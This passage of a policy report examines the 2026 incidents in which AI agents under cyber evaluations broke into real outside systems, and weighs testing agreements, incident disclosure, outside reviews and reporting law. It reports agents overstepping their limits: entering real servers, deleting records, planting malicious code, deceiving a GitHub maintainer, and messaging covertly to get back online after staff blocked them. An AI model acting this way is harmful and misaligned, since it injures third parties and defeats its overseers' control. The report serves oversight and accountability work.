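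Under that guarantee, the developer keeps no record of a test, so it can't review the test later the way Anthropic reviewed its own runs in July, and it may not notice an agent attacking an outside party. The developer could keep the guarantee and still stop such an attack by running a live filter that can halt the agent but keeps nothing it reads. Anthropic's new classifier could in principle work this way. It is not public whether AISI's July test ran under such a guarantee.

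### The British memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, signed the memoranda for the government. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) was the first of the three, in February. Under it, the two sides continue a research collaboration through AISI on what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and is more tentative, since the partners "may" set up a new programme for sharing technical information.

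Google DeepMind made the firmest promise. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company promises to give AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. On the day the government published it, Isaac and Larter (2025) announced a further memorandum on safety research in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*. Beaumont also lists the Canadian company Cohere as a partner. The Australian Government (2026) published a similar memorandum with Anthropic in April, also framed as a statement of shared intent.

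All three British texts are voluntary and not legally binding. None of them affects any binding agreements between the parties, so stricter unpublished terms may exist. Even the Google DeepMind memorandum sets no number of days for testing and does not mention disabled safeguards. None of the three covers internet access, isolation, monitoring or harm to an outside party. The closest provision, in the Google DeepMind memorandum, requires a data sharing agreement before the partners process personal data between them, but it does not apply to data an agent takes from an outside party's server.

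Most of the text in the memoranda covers matters other than testing. Google DeepMind is to explore a version of its Gemini models for government departments, OpenAI is to help find ways of building AI infrastructure in Britain, and Anthropic is to help citizens get information from the state online. The department that houses AISI is therefore also seeking the companies as suppliers and investors. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part neither helps nor hurts the company in competing for government contracts. The memorandum has no similar clause to protect AISI's findings from the department's interest in staying on good terms with a supplier.

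### The American agreements and the unpublished framework

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI's new name, which AISI and Reuters were both using in October. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* reports that President Trump signed an order at the end of September telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which probably explains the change. CAISSI remains the industry's main contact in the US government for testing, and its mandate includes voluntary agreements with both developers and evaluators.

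CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that evaluators from other parts of government may take part. The announcement summarises the agreements but does not give their terms.

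The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, which makes an accident like AISI's less likely. That protection doesn't apply to the unclassified evaluations, which CAISI is responsible for leading. If an accident did happen in classified testing, secrecy would make it harder for the people affected to find out.

A second arrangement supplements these agreements. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump issued on 2 June, gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking ability. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified benchmarks. If it is,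 the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The order uses that phrase for organisations that get the model early to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, so it covers more than trusted testing partners.

The order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement. A developer can decline to ask, offer less than 30 days, or release a model that worries the government. The order also lists protections that come with access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, limits on use, and nondisclosure. These terms are sensible for a valuable and dangerous model, but they are meant to keep the model and its secrets from getting out, and an agent can attack an outside party's website without any such leak.

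The finished framework may deal with this. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had met its deadline but would not disclose the contents. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) found it still unpublished on 10 September. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the companies under test knew more about the rules than the people an agent might attack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that the administration finished its work only weeks after agents had broken into real companies. The drafters therefore had good reason to think about containment, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

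According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, the administration also planned in October to have three senior CAISSI officials report to the White House's science and cyber directors. An official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move may speed up decisions, but it may also make it harder for the centre to publish results that the White House would prefer to keep quiet.

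Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the UK, the British and American institutes are to work towards best practices in measuring models and to exchange staff. The exchange could spread what AISI has learned about containment, though the stated purpose is to measure models and better understand what they can do.

### A government institute and a paid contractor

Taxpayers fund AISI, and its memorandum with Google DeepMind creates no financial commitment on either side. Developers pay contractors such as Irregular for their work. A contractor that is difficult with a developer therefore risks losing income, while AISI would risk losing access but keep its budget.

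AISI published its own report on the July incident. It told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August and published the next day, which left OpenAI very little time to ask for changes. By contrast, the public learned about the break-ins that originated in Irregular's environments from Irregular's clients. Irregular publishes some of its work, including its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't read the contracts that determine whether a client can veto publication.

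Either kind of evaluator can refuse to run a test, and so can the developer. In 2026, Irregular paused the evaluations in which OpenAI's models had reached the internet, and AISI and Anthropic paused tests after their own incidents. But a contractor loses business during a long pause, which gives it a reason to resume early.

The White House is now extending the paid arrangement. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to build internal controls and have outside auditors assess them, in part to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". TechSpot noted that the companies can apparently pick their own evaluators and keep the findings private. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White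 House announced no means of enforcement. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) found no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Reactions to the accord have split predictably. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a positive step in many ways, with open questions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a giant loophole and asked who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. Her question is still fair, because a developer that chooses its auditor, pays it and can keep its findings private has far more control over that auditor than OpenAI or Anthropic has over AISI.

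### Who does what when a test goes wrong

An external cyber evaluation involves at least five duties towards people outside it. Someone has to approve any internet access, check the isolation, monitor the run, be able to stop it, and tell the other parties about any incident. Neither the British memoranda nor the American order assigns any of these duties.

The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access is an example of what can follow. Their contract may have required one of them to check that the environments were offline, and that company failed to do it, or each may have assumed that the other had sealed them. Anthropic concluded that somebody should have checked, which suggests that nobody was clearly responsible for doing so. In either case, the mistake went unnoticed for months because neither company's routine work would have exposed it. Irregular could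 build a working challenge without knowing what the prompt claimed about the internet, and Anthropic could score the results without looking at the network.

The contractor or institute that builds the test environment can inspect its network, so it should normally be the one to prove that the environment is sealed. The developer usually runs the model on its own computers, so it can end every run at once by closing the evaluator's connection to the model, even if the evaluator's controls have failed or its staff are asleep. If an agreement let each partner stop a test without the other's consent, a single failure would be less likely to disable both ways of stopping it.

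| Duty | AISI's July test | Irregular's environments, Anthropic's models | A workable division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve internet access | AISI chose to allow it | Nobody; Anthropic thought there was none | The evaluator asks, and the developer must agree in writing |
| Check the isolation | AISI's virtual machines held, but the internet was open by design | Nobody checked every route before the tests | The builder of the environment, with a second check by the other partner |
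| Watch the run | AISI's general security monitoring | Mostly automated review of sampled transcripts afterwards | The evaluator watches the network, the developer the model's output |
| Stop the run | AISI, within an hour of the alert | Nobody, since no alarm went off | Either partner, alone |
| Tell the other partner | AISI told OpenAI six days after stopping the runs | Anthropic told Irregular four days after starting its review | Whoever finds the problem, within a fixed number of hours |

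The last column is a proposal based on what failed in 2026, and partners could reasonably divide the work in other ways. For instance, a developer might refuse to approve internet access because it would then share the blame for what the agent did online. That is a reason to decide on access before the test. The developer has already made a comparable decision by agreeing to switch off its classifiers, and the risk to outsiders depends on both decisions together.

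One of the partners also needs to be responsible for telling the outside party. In its August account of the break-in at a real website, OpenAI wrote that "affected third parties were notified", without stating whether it or Irregular had notified them. Each partner has a reason to leave this to the other, since the evaluator knows what the agent did, the model is the developer's, and whoever makes contact first will have to answer questions.

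### OpenAI's review of outside testing

OpenAI came closest to naming the missing terms. In August it promised a review that would cover isolation, credentials and other controls on the test itself, as well as how it agrees on scope with outside testers and assesses requests to lower safeguards. It also promised clearer procedures for reporting and escalating incidents. OpenAI would have had little reason to announce a review if its existing terms were already clear on all these points, so they were probably vague on at least some.

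The list fits the failures well. A rule on scope would have required AISI to tell its agents what they could do on the internet. Expectations for isolation would have covered Irregular's environments, and rules on credentials might have covered the GitHub token that agents shared in AISI's test. The list is weaker on outsiders because it doesn't distinguish notifying a testing partner from notifying a stranger whose server an agent has entered, which are different tasks with different obstacles.

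OpenAI also said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers "in the coming weeks", the same timetable it gave for the review. It is unclear what the meeting or the review has produced. A company could follow all of OpenAI's November framework without settling what an outside tester must do. Anthropic asked its partners to run supervised break-out attempts, which shows that a developer can add a safety duty to a testing relationship without waiting for the rest of the industry.

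A joint meeting still has an advantage over separate reviews because it could produce common rules for evaluators such as Irregular and AISI, which both test models from competing developers. If each developer writes its own rules, an evaluator comparing seven models could face several definitions of a reportable incident and several people with the right to halt the test. Common rules would be easier to follow, especially when an incident happens overnight.

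### Does voluntary access make evaluators dependent?

Depending on developers for access could discourage an institute from publishing embarrassing results. A developer decides whether an evaluator sees a model, in what form and for how long, so an institute that publishes such results may get the next model late, or with its safeguards locked on. The developer doesn't have to threaten this, because staff who want to keep testing will anticipate it. The British memoranda add pressure by tying access to a wider commercial relationship. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

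AISI's record in 2026 counts against the strong version of this argument. Six weeks after AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside parties in simulations, OpenAI gave it pre-release access to GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off. Beaumont says developers keep coming back because AISI's evaluations are rigorous and grounded in real risks. Companies do benefit from the evaluations, for example when they find vulnerabilities before an attacker does. But one example can't rule out less visible effects. Outsiders can't count the findings an evaluator softened or the tests it never asked to run, and a smaller evaluator would be easier to drop than a government institute.

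Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, argues that governments should test the most advanced models before release and that the law should require this testing. Microsoft already has an agreement with CAISSI, so the rule would require its rivals to accept what it has accepted voluntarily. That may be part of the appeal, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Voluntary access is least reliable when a developer has something to hide, which is also when testing matters most.

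The usual reply is that forcing companies to take part would make testing less useful. A law can make a company hand over a model, but it is much harder to make the company's engineers explain how to get the best out of it, and AISI considers those conversations necessary for good work. A company facing a legal test might also share only what the law requires and send its lawyers to the meetings. Stricter contract terms could similarly discourage evaluators. A university group would probably stop testing dangerous abilities if it had to accept unlimited responsibility for anything an agent did.

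This objection is serious for some terms, such as unlimited liability, which might well drive small evaluators away. But a clause naming the person who checks the connection, a shared emergency telephone number, or a right for both sides to stop the run would not deter them. These terms take a few hours to negotiate. Developers and evaluators already accept far more burdensome ones to protect the model, such as code names and restricted staff lists, and have kept testing. Such clauses would still matter if testing became compulsory, because a government testing models under a statutory power would need to know whether it or the developer had to check that the range was offline.

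## Who was told about the incidents, when, and who checked the accounts?

The published agreements between testing partners set no timetable for reporting an accident, so in the summer of 2026 each organisation chose whom to tell and when. Most reported accidents quickly once they knew about them, and the long delays came before anyone had noticed. Since then, the organisations involved have done most of the checking of the accounts themselves.

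### How one disclosure led to the next

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Anthropic began its own review on 23 July, citing OpenAI's disclosure as the reason, and had found three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to reach the three organisations its models had broken into. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about the break-in during its test of OpenAI's models. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

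AISI discovered its case separately, through its own alarm on 28 July. It told OpenAI on 3 August, and both published posts the next day. OpenAI's post covered both AISI's test and Irregular's. Before publishing, AISI had also told GitHub, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the GitHub users the agents had interacted with. AISI's blog post does not include the dates when it told GitHub and Anthropic.

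The AI Incident Database lists a later case, from August, in which a Meta model reportedly exploited a flaw in a real service during a cyber evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a September report by NBC News that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. They also cite a page where OpenAI now posts notices of such incidents. OpenAI added a notice about a site called DSEwiki on 5 September and one about RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby programs, on 11 September. Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident on 9 September.

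This sequence is the best argument for disclosing incidents publicly. Anthropic's records had contained evidence of a break-in since January, but the company searched them only after a competitor's admission prompted it to. If OpenAI had settled the matter privately with Hugging Face, Irregular's environments might well have stayed online longer.

In their posts of 30 July and 4 August, Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI described the partners and outside parties they or Irregular had contacted. None mentioned telling a national cyber security authority. AISI pointed readers to guidance from the NCSC, the British authority, but did not say whether it had told the NCSC about the incident. It may well have done so, since the NCSC later helped it rebuild its controls. Such an authority could have helped Anthropic, which was still trying to reach one of the affected organisations when it published.

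### Where the time went

The table gives the delays that can be worked out from the organisations' own dates.

| Case | From event to detection | From detection to notice | From notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | At least 3 days | Hugging Face already knew | 2 days, counted from OpenAI's alert |
| Anthropic's three incidents | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days, over a weekend | 3 days |
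| Anthropic's fourth incident | 6 to 8 months | No date given | At most 6 weeks, counted from detection |
| Irregular's test of OpenAI's models | No date given | No date given | 6 days after Irregular told OpenAI |
| AISI's July test | 3 days | 6 days to OpenAI, at most 7 to GitHub | 1 day after AISI told OpenAI |

OpenAI published two days after detecting an incident, Anthropic six and AISI seven, which are respectable times. But in the earliest of Anthropic's July cases, more than nine-tenths of the time between the break-in and the announcement passed before anyone at the company knew about it, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have made almost no difference to the affected organisation.

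"Detection" can also mean different things here. For AISI, it means when an automated alert went off. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, but one of its teams had seen the first signs in late May, seven or eight weeks earlier. A Washington Post article listed in the AI Incident Database said OpenAI's staff "didn't notice for weeks". If detection is dated to May, OpenAI's record looks much more like Anthropic's than like AISI's.

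AISI's six-day delay in telling OpenAI is harder to explain. It had more than 200,000 messages to review, and it may have found the GPT-5.6 Sol run late. But it knew on the first day that something had gone badly wrong in a test that included OpenAI's model. A short call, even with few details, would have let OpenAI start looking for similar behaviour elsewhere.

### What the accounts contained

| | Anthropic, 30 July | AISI, 4 August | OpenAI on Irregular's test, 4 August |
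|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 141,006 reviewed, 6 with break-ins | 122 reviewed, 10 with unsanctioned actions | No figure |
| Models | Two named, one unnamed research model | Two named, five unnamed | "OpenAI models" |
| Dates of the activity | Earliest in April | 25 to 28 July | None |
| Cause | A misunderstanding with Irregular that left the internet on | Open internet access, no purpose-built monitoring, missing instructions, faulty prompts | A misconfigured test environment |
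| Transcripts | One promised | Short extracts | None |
| Outside parties | PyPI named, three organisations unnamed | GitHub named, maintainers unnamed | Website unnamed |

AISI's account is the most useful of the three because it gives exact dates and the number of runs for the two models that misbehaved. OpenAI's account of the Irregular case is the least detailed. It omits the date, the model name and the number of runs, so outsiders can't tell whether the incident was a single bad run or a frequent problem.

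OpenAI was more forthcoming about AISI's test, explaining, for instance, that the agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments. But it had learned of the incident from AISI only the day before, so the agreement between their accounts isn't independent confirmation.

Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into. This was a good reason, because a transcript of a break-in is close to instructions for repeating it, and the organisations were still repairing their systems in July. The exception was the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a package to PyPI. Anthropic promised in July to release it within a week, lightly redacted, and released a public copy on 9 September with its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

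AISI used bracketed placeholders for the maintainer's name, details of his project and the code name of the range. The project's history is public on GitHub, so even a small detail could let a reader identify him.

The case for redacting a model's reasoning is weaker, because the reasoning usually still makes sense without the names. Järviniemi and colleagues printed examples of 14 of the 15 bad arguments they catalogued. One of these arguments is that the environment must be synthetic because its clocks show 2026, which was the correct year. Mythos 5 used this argument in 12% of its answers when AISI's researchers asked whether the maintainer was real. Anthropic had reported in July that the model used the same argument while uploading its package to PyPI. These were separate incidents with separate transcripts, so in this case one organisation's account supports the other's.

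AISI and Anthropic's joint work on AISI's incident provides less of a check. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts of AISI's test, while a larger group got redacted copies. The two teams discussed their findings as they worked and published on the same day, so their shared conclusion that Mythos 5 behaved worst is not fully independent. XenoSpectrum pointed out that they differed on why the newer models behaved better, which is some evidence that neither team simply deferred to the other.

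AISI's October study also concentrated on the most serious run. Anthropic, which made Mythos 5, examined the other eight as well, so the company is the public's main source on how the model reasoned in those runs.

### How the first accounts held up

Anthropic has had to revise its July account considerably. Anthropic had missed an incident and left out deleted records, and it later withdrew its view that the fault lay mainly in the test. In the account's most reassuring passage, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. When Anthropic replayed that run, the model kept attacking in most of the replays, and in September Anthropic conceded that the original outcome may have been lucky.

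Anthropic's July post also contained a smaller error. Near the top, Anthropic wrote that the two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the activity. In its closing comparison with OpenAI, it made the same claim about "the affected organizations" in general, although it was still trying to reach one of them and could not have learned this from that organisation. By September, it had notified everyone affected.

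Anthropic blames its wish to disclose quickly for two of the larger errors, the missed incident and the claims about what Claude believed.

That explanation is only partly convincing. AISI published after about the same interval, and its August account has needed much less correction, largely because AISI claimed less. It wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and it published a proper study of the question 80 days later. AISI had only 122 runs to read, while Anthropic had 141,006, which excuses Anthropic for missing an incident but not for how it interpreted the model's beliefs. A company in a hurry can report which systems its model entered and when, and address the model's beliefs later.

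### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic found most of its cases only because it had kept its transcripts and later reviewed them. Other evaluators will probably copy this method, so its weaknesses matter.

The first review failed because Anthropic's search for runs to examine missed a set that also had internet access. A better reviewer, human or machine, would not have helped, because those runs were not in the files provided. Anthropic lacked a complete list of its evaluations showing the actual network connection of each. Such a list would have been hard to compile because people were mistaken about the connections.

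The second review, of 481 million transcripts, found all four known incidents again. That is encouraging, but a scan with only a 50% chance of catching any one incident would still catch all four about one time in 16. The scan's designers also knew what the four incidents looked like. A stronger test would plant invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many the scan finds.

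A review should give more weight to what an agent did than to how it explained itself. Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled the monitors that were reading its reasoning, though they did catch the other incidents. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions during a run, reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tried them on the same incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own study, which relied heavily on models' reasoning and answers that they had no clear way to verify.

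Transcripts show only the agent's side of an incident, however well an investigator reads them. AISI could see that its agent had sent files to a maintainer, but not whether he had opened them. Finding that out requires the recipient's help or logs from the systems the agent reached.

A search for break-ins can also overlook near misses. In August, Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In the tests that used its sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out, but it did find several configuration errors that models had used, none of which led to harm outside the sandbox. Evaluators most need to hear about errors like these because they can still fix them easily.

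METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outside parties, and promised a fuller update. The result is hard to weigh without the number of runs or the method, but publishing it was useful because evaluators that find nothing usually don't report it. In September the research group Transluce, whose report Järviniemi and colleagues cite, described early rogue agent activity it had found on the website urlquery.net. That kind of search doesn't require a developer's cooperation, but it can only find what agents leave in public.

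### What METR has been asked to review

AISI and Anthropic have both asked METR to review their incidents. As of early December 2026, neither review appears to have produced public findings.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is better documented than its arrangement with AISI. It covers all four incidents, gives METR transcripts from outside the period when they occurred, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. It lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. If the eight weeks started when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, so an extension would explain the silence. AISI was still settling the scope of its review with METR in August. By 23 October it was sharing transcripts and "relevant access".

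On 28 July, by coincidence the day of AISI's alarm, METR had set out what it thinks an outside investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. It asks for access that includes running the models and analysing their training data. The training data could matter a good deal here, because AISI's researchers could not test their suspicion that training had encouraged motivated reasoning. In describing METR's access, Anthropic has mentioned transcripts, staff and sampling from the models, but not training data.

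METR has finished one review of this kind. On 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a "brief independent investigation" of the Hugging Face incident.

### How much an outside reader can check

METR also published two assessments of Anthropic this autumn that are separate from the incident reviews but easily confused with them. The two assessments together give a fair idea of what an outsider can expect.

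In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

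The reviewers had much wider access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competing developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material, so readers can see roughly how much is missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

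The reviewers with narrow access published everything they wrote, while those with wide access had to withhold the best material they saw. Two assessments on different subjects don't establish a rule, but the incident reviews may well face the same trade-off between access and publication, because the transcripts contain other people's credentials as well as Anthropic's secrets.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that developers give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR's researchers had received it. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues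 that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from hosts some of these employees.

This objection seems right about authority, because METR works under a contract and lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers. The evidence on closeness is more mixed, since the October review was blunt about a company that could have suppressed it. METR's reviews are worth having as an expert second opinion, but Anthropic or AISI could still decline the next one.

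Sharing transcripts also creates a risk for the people in them, because each additional organisation that holds the unredacted versions could leak a maintainer's details. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and had tried in May to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

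### Who checks AISI

AISI said publicly that its incident warranted "scrutiny, transparency, and action" (quoted in Out-Law News). It has been very transparent, but the scrutiny has come mostly from AISI itself, which investigated the incident and also judged when it could resume testing. Its October study was openly limited to the model's failings, and Anthropic has an interest in how much of the blame falls on the model rather than the test. METR's review could examine AISI's own decisions, if its scope allows.

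Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed the wider subject in its November report. A select committee can call witnesses and ask for papers, and it does not depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model. It is better placed than METR to ask who approved open internet access in July and why OpenAI heard about the incident six days late, but much less suited to reading the transcripts.

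### Publishing quickly, and the temptation not to look

Publishing quickly can harm the organisations affected. When Anthropic published on 30 July, it had not yet reached the third organisation, and its post mentioned the kinds of weakness that Claude had exploited, such as a debugging page that exposed credentials. The post named nobody, so an attacker would have had trouble finding the victim, but the owner may still have had an unrepaired weakness it did not know about. Waiting for every owner to reply also carries a risk, because one unanswered email could delay a warning that other evaluators need. Anthropic could have published the dates, the number of incidents and the faulty connection on 30 July, and withheld the methods until the owners had made their repairs.

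The harder problem is that an organisation has to search for incidents before it can disclose them. Anthropic searched its records, found three break-ins and got a week of bad headlines, while a company that did not search had nothing to announce. Staying silent carries some risk, because victims sometimes discover an intrusion themselves, as Hugging Face did, and journalists or researchers may find traces. That risk looks small in Anthropic's July cases, because the organisations Anthropic first contacted might never have known about the break-ins without its review.

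A requirement to search past runs might change this incentive, but praise for candour won't do much. The requirement would need to cover every evaluator that runs agents with reduced safeguards. Each would have to publish its results at fixed intervals, even when it found nothing, and state how many runs it held, how many it searched and how it tested the search. Anthropic has said it will set up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. The search should be manageable for a small evaluator with a few hundred runs a year, since AISI needed only a week to review its 122 runs and write them up.

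## Which incidents must be reported by law, and by whom?

No law clearly required anyone to report AISI's July incident. Three American states have passed reporting laws for the most advanced AI models, but neither AISI's incident nor the break-ins from Irregular's environments came close to the level of harm at which those laws require a report. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold and may have required Anthropic to report its worst break-in. All of these laws place the duty to report on the developer, not on an institute or contractor that runs a test.

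### Three American laws with one definition

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so only California's law could have applied to the events of 2026. All three require a "frontier developer" to report "critical safety incidents", a term they define identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists four kinds of incident:

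- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

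A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

| Law | Deadline | Recipient | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|
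| SB 53, California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developers |
| RAISE Act, New York | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Frontier developers, with an exception for academic institutions |
| SB 315, Illinois | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | Frontier developers |

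Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the California deadlines, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* gives New York's. The Illinois deadlines come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one that became law.

A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's reporting duty applies regardless of the developer's revenue. AISI and Irregular test other organisations' models, so they fall outside the definition. The engrossed Illinois bill limits "person" to individuals and nongovernmental bodies, which would exempt a government institute even if it trained a frontier model. The bill also excludes lawful US federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and this exclusion would cover lawful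 testing by CAISI.

The developer's duty to report extends to tests run by others. In Illinois it covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of the developer's frontier models, whoever was running the model at the time. Anthropic would therefore have to report an incident at AISI that met the definition. But the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred, so an evaluator that delays telling the developer postpones the deadline without breaking any of these laws. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had also acted out of scope in the July test.

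### The two cases under the American definition

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open source project. Nobody accessed the model's weights and nobody was hurt, so the clauses on weights and loss of control don't apply. The catastrophic-risk clause lists unsupervised cyberattacks, but it doesn't apply either, because the incident caused no deaths and no billion-dollar loss.

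The remaining possibility is deception, but the clause requires deception against the frontier developer to subvert that developer's controls. Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer and other GitHub users at length, and Anthropic was not running the test. Even if a court treated AISI as standing in for Anthropic, someone would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. One could argue that the risk did increase, since a model that mounts a supply-chain attack unprompted might one day target a far more widely used project. But that argument is unlikely to save the claim if the developer was not the one deceived.

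In the Irregular case, Claude Opus 4.7 entered a real company's database, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The incident does not meet the weights, catastrophic-risk or loss-of-control clauses, for the same reasons as before. It more clearly does not meet the deception clause, because the internet connection was open by mistake and the model had no barrier to get around. Anthropic also reported that Claude did not try to conceal evidence in these incidents. This case is therefore further from the definition than the attack that people stopped, even though it is the one with real losses.

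OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face comes closest to requiring a report, and Arnold and Llerena tested it against the deception clause. They thought OpenAI's models might have used deceptive techniques, although one could also say that the models used every available means to solve the task. The evaluation measured hacking skill and was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company, so the exception for evaluations designed to elicit the behavior arguably did not apply. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used a hidden message system and got back online after its staff blocked them. Those facts make it easier to show that the agents subverted controls, but they are weaker evidence of deception and don't bear on the scale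 of the risk.

Reports under these laws would give the authorities little information. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to Counsel Stack, a legal database. California and Illinois both exempt the reports from their public records laws. Members of the public can also file reports, so a maintainer who believed an incident qualified could send one. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, the state's first summary of the reports is not due until January 2029 and would be anonymised.

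### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU's duty is broader. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

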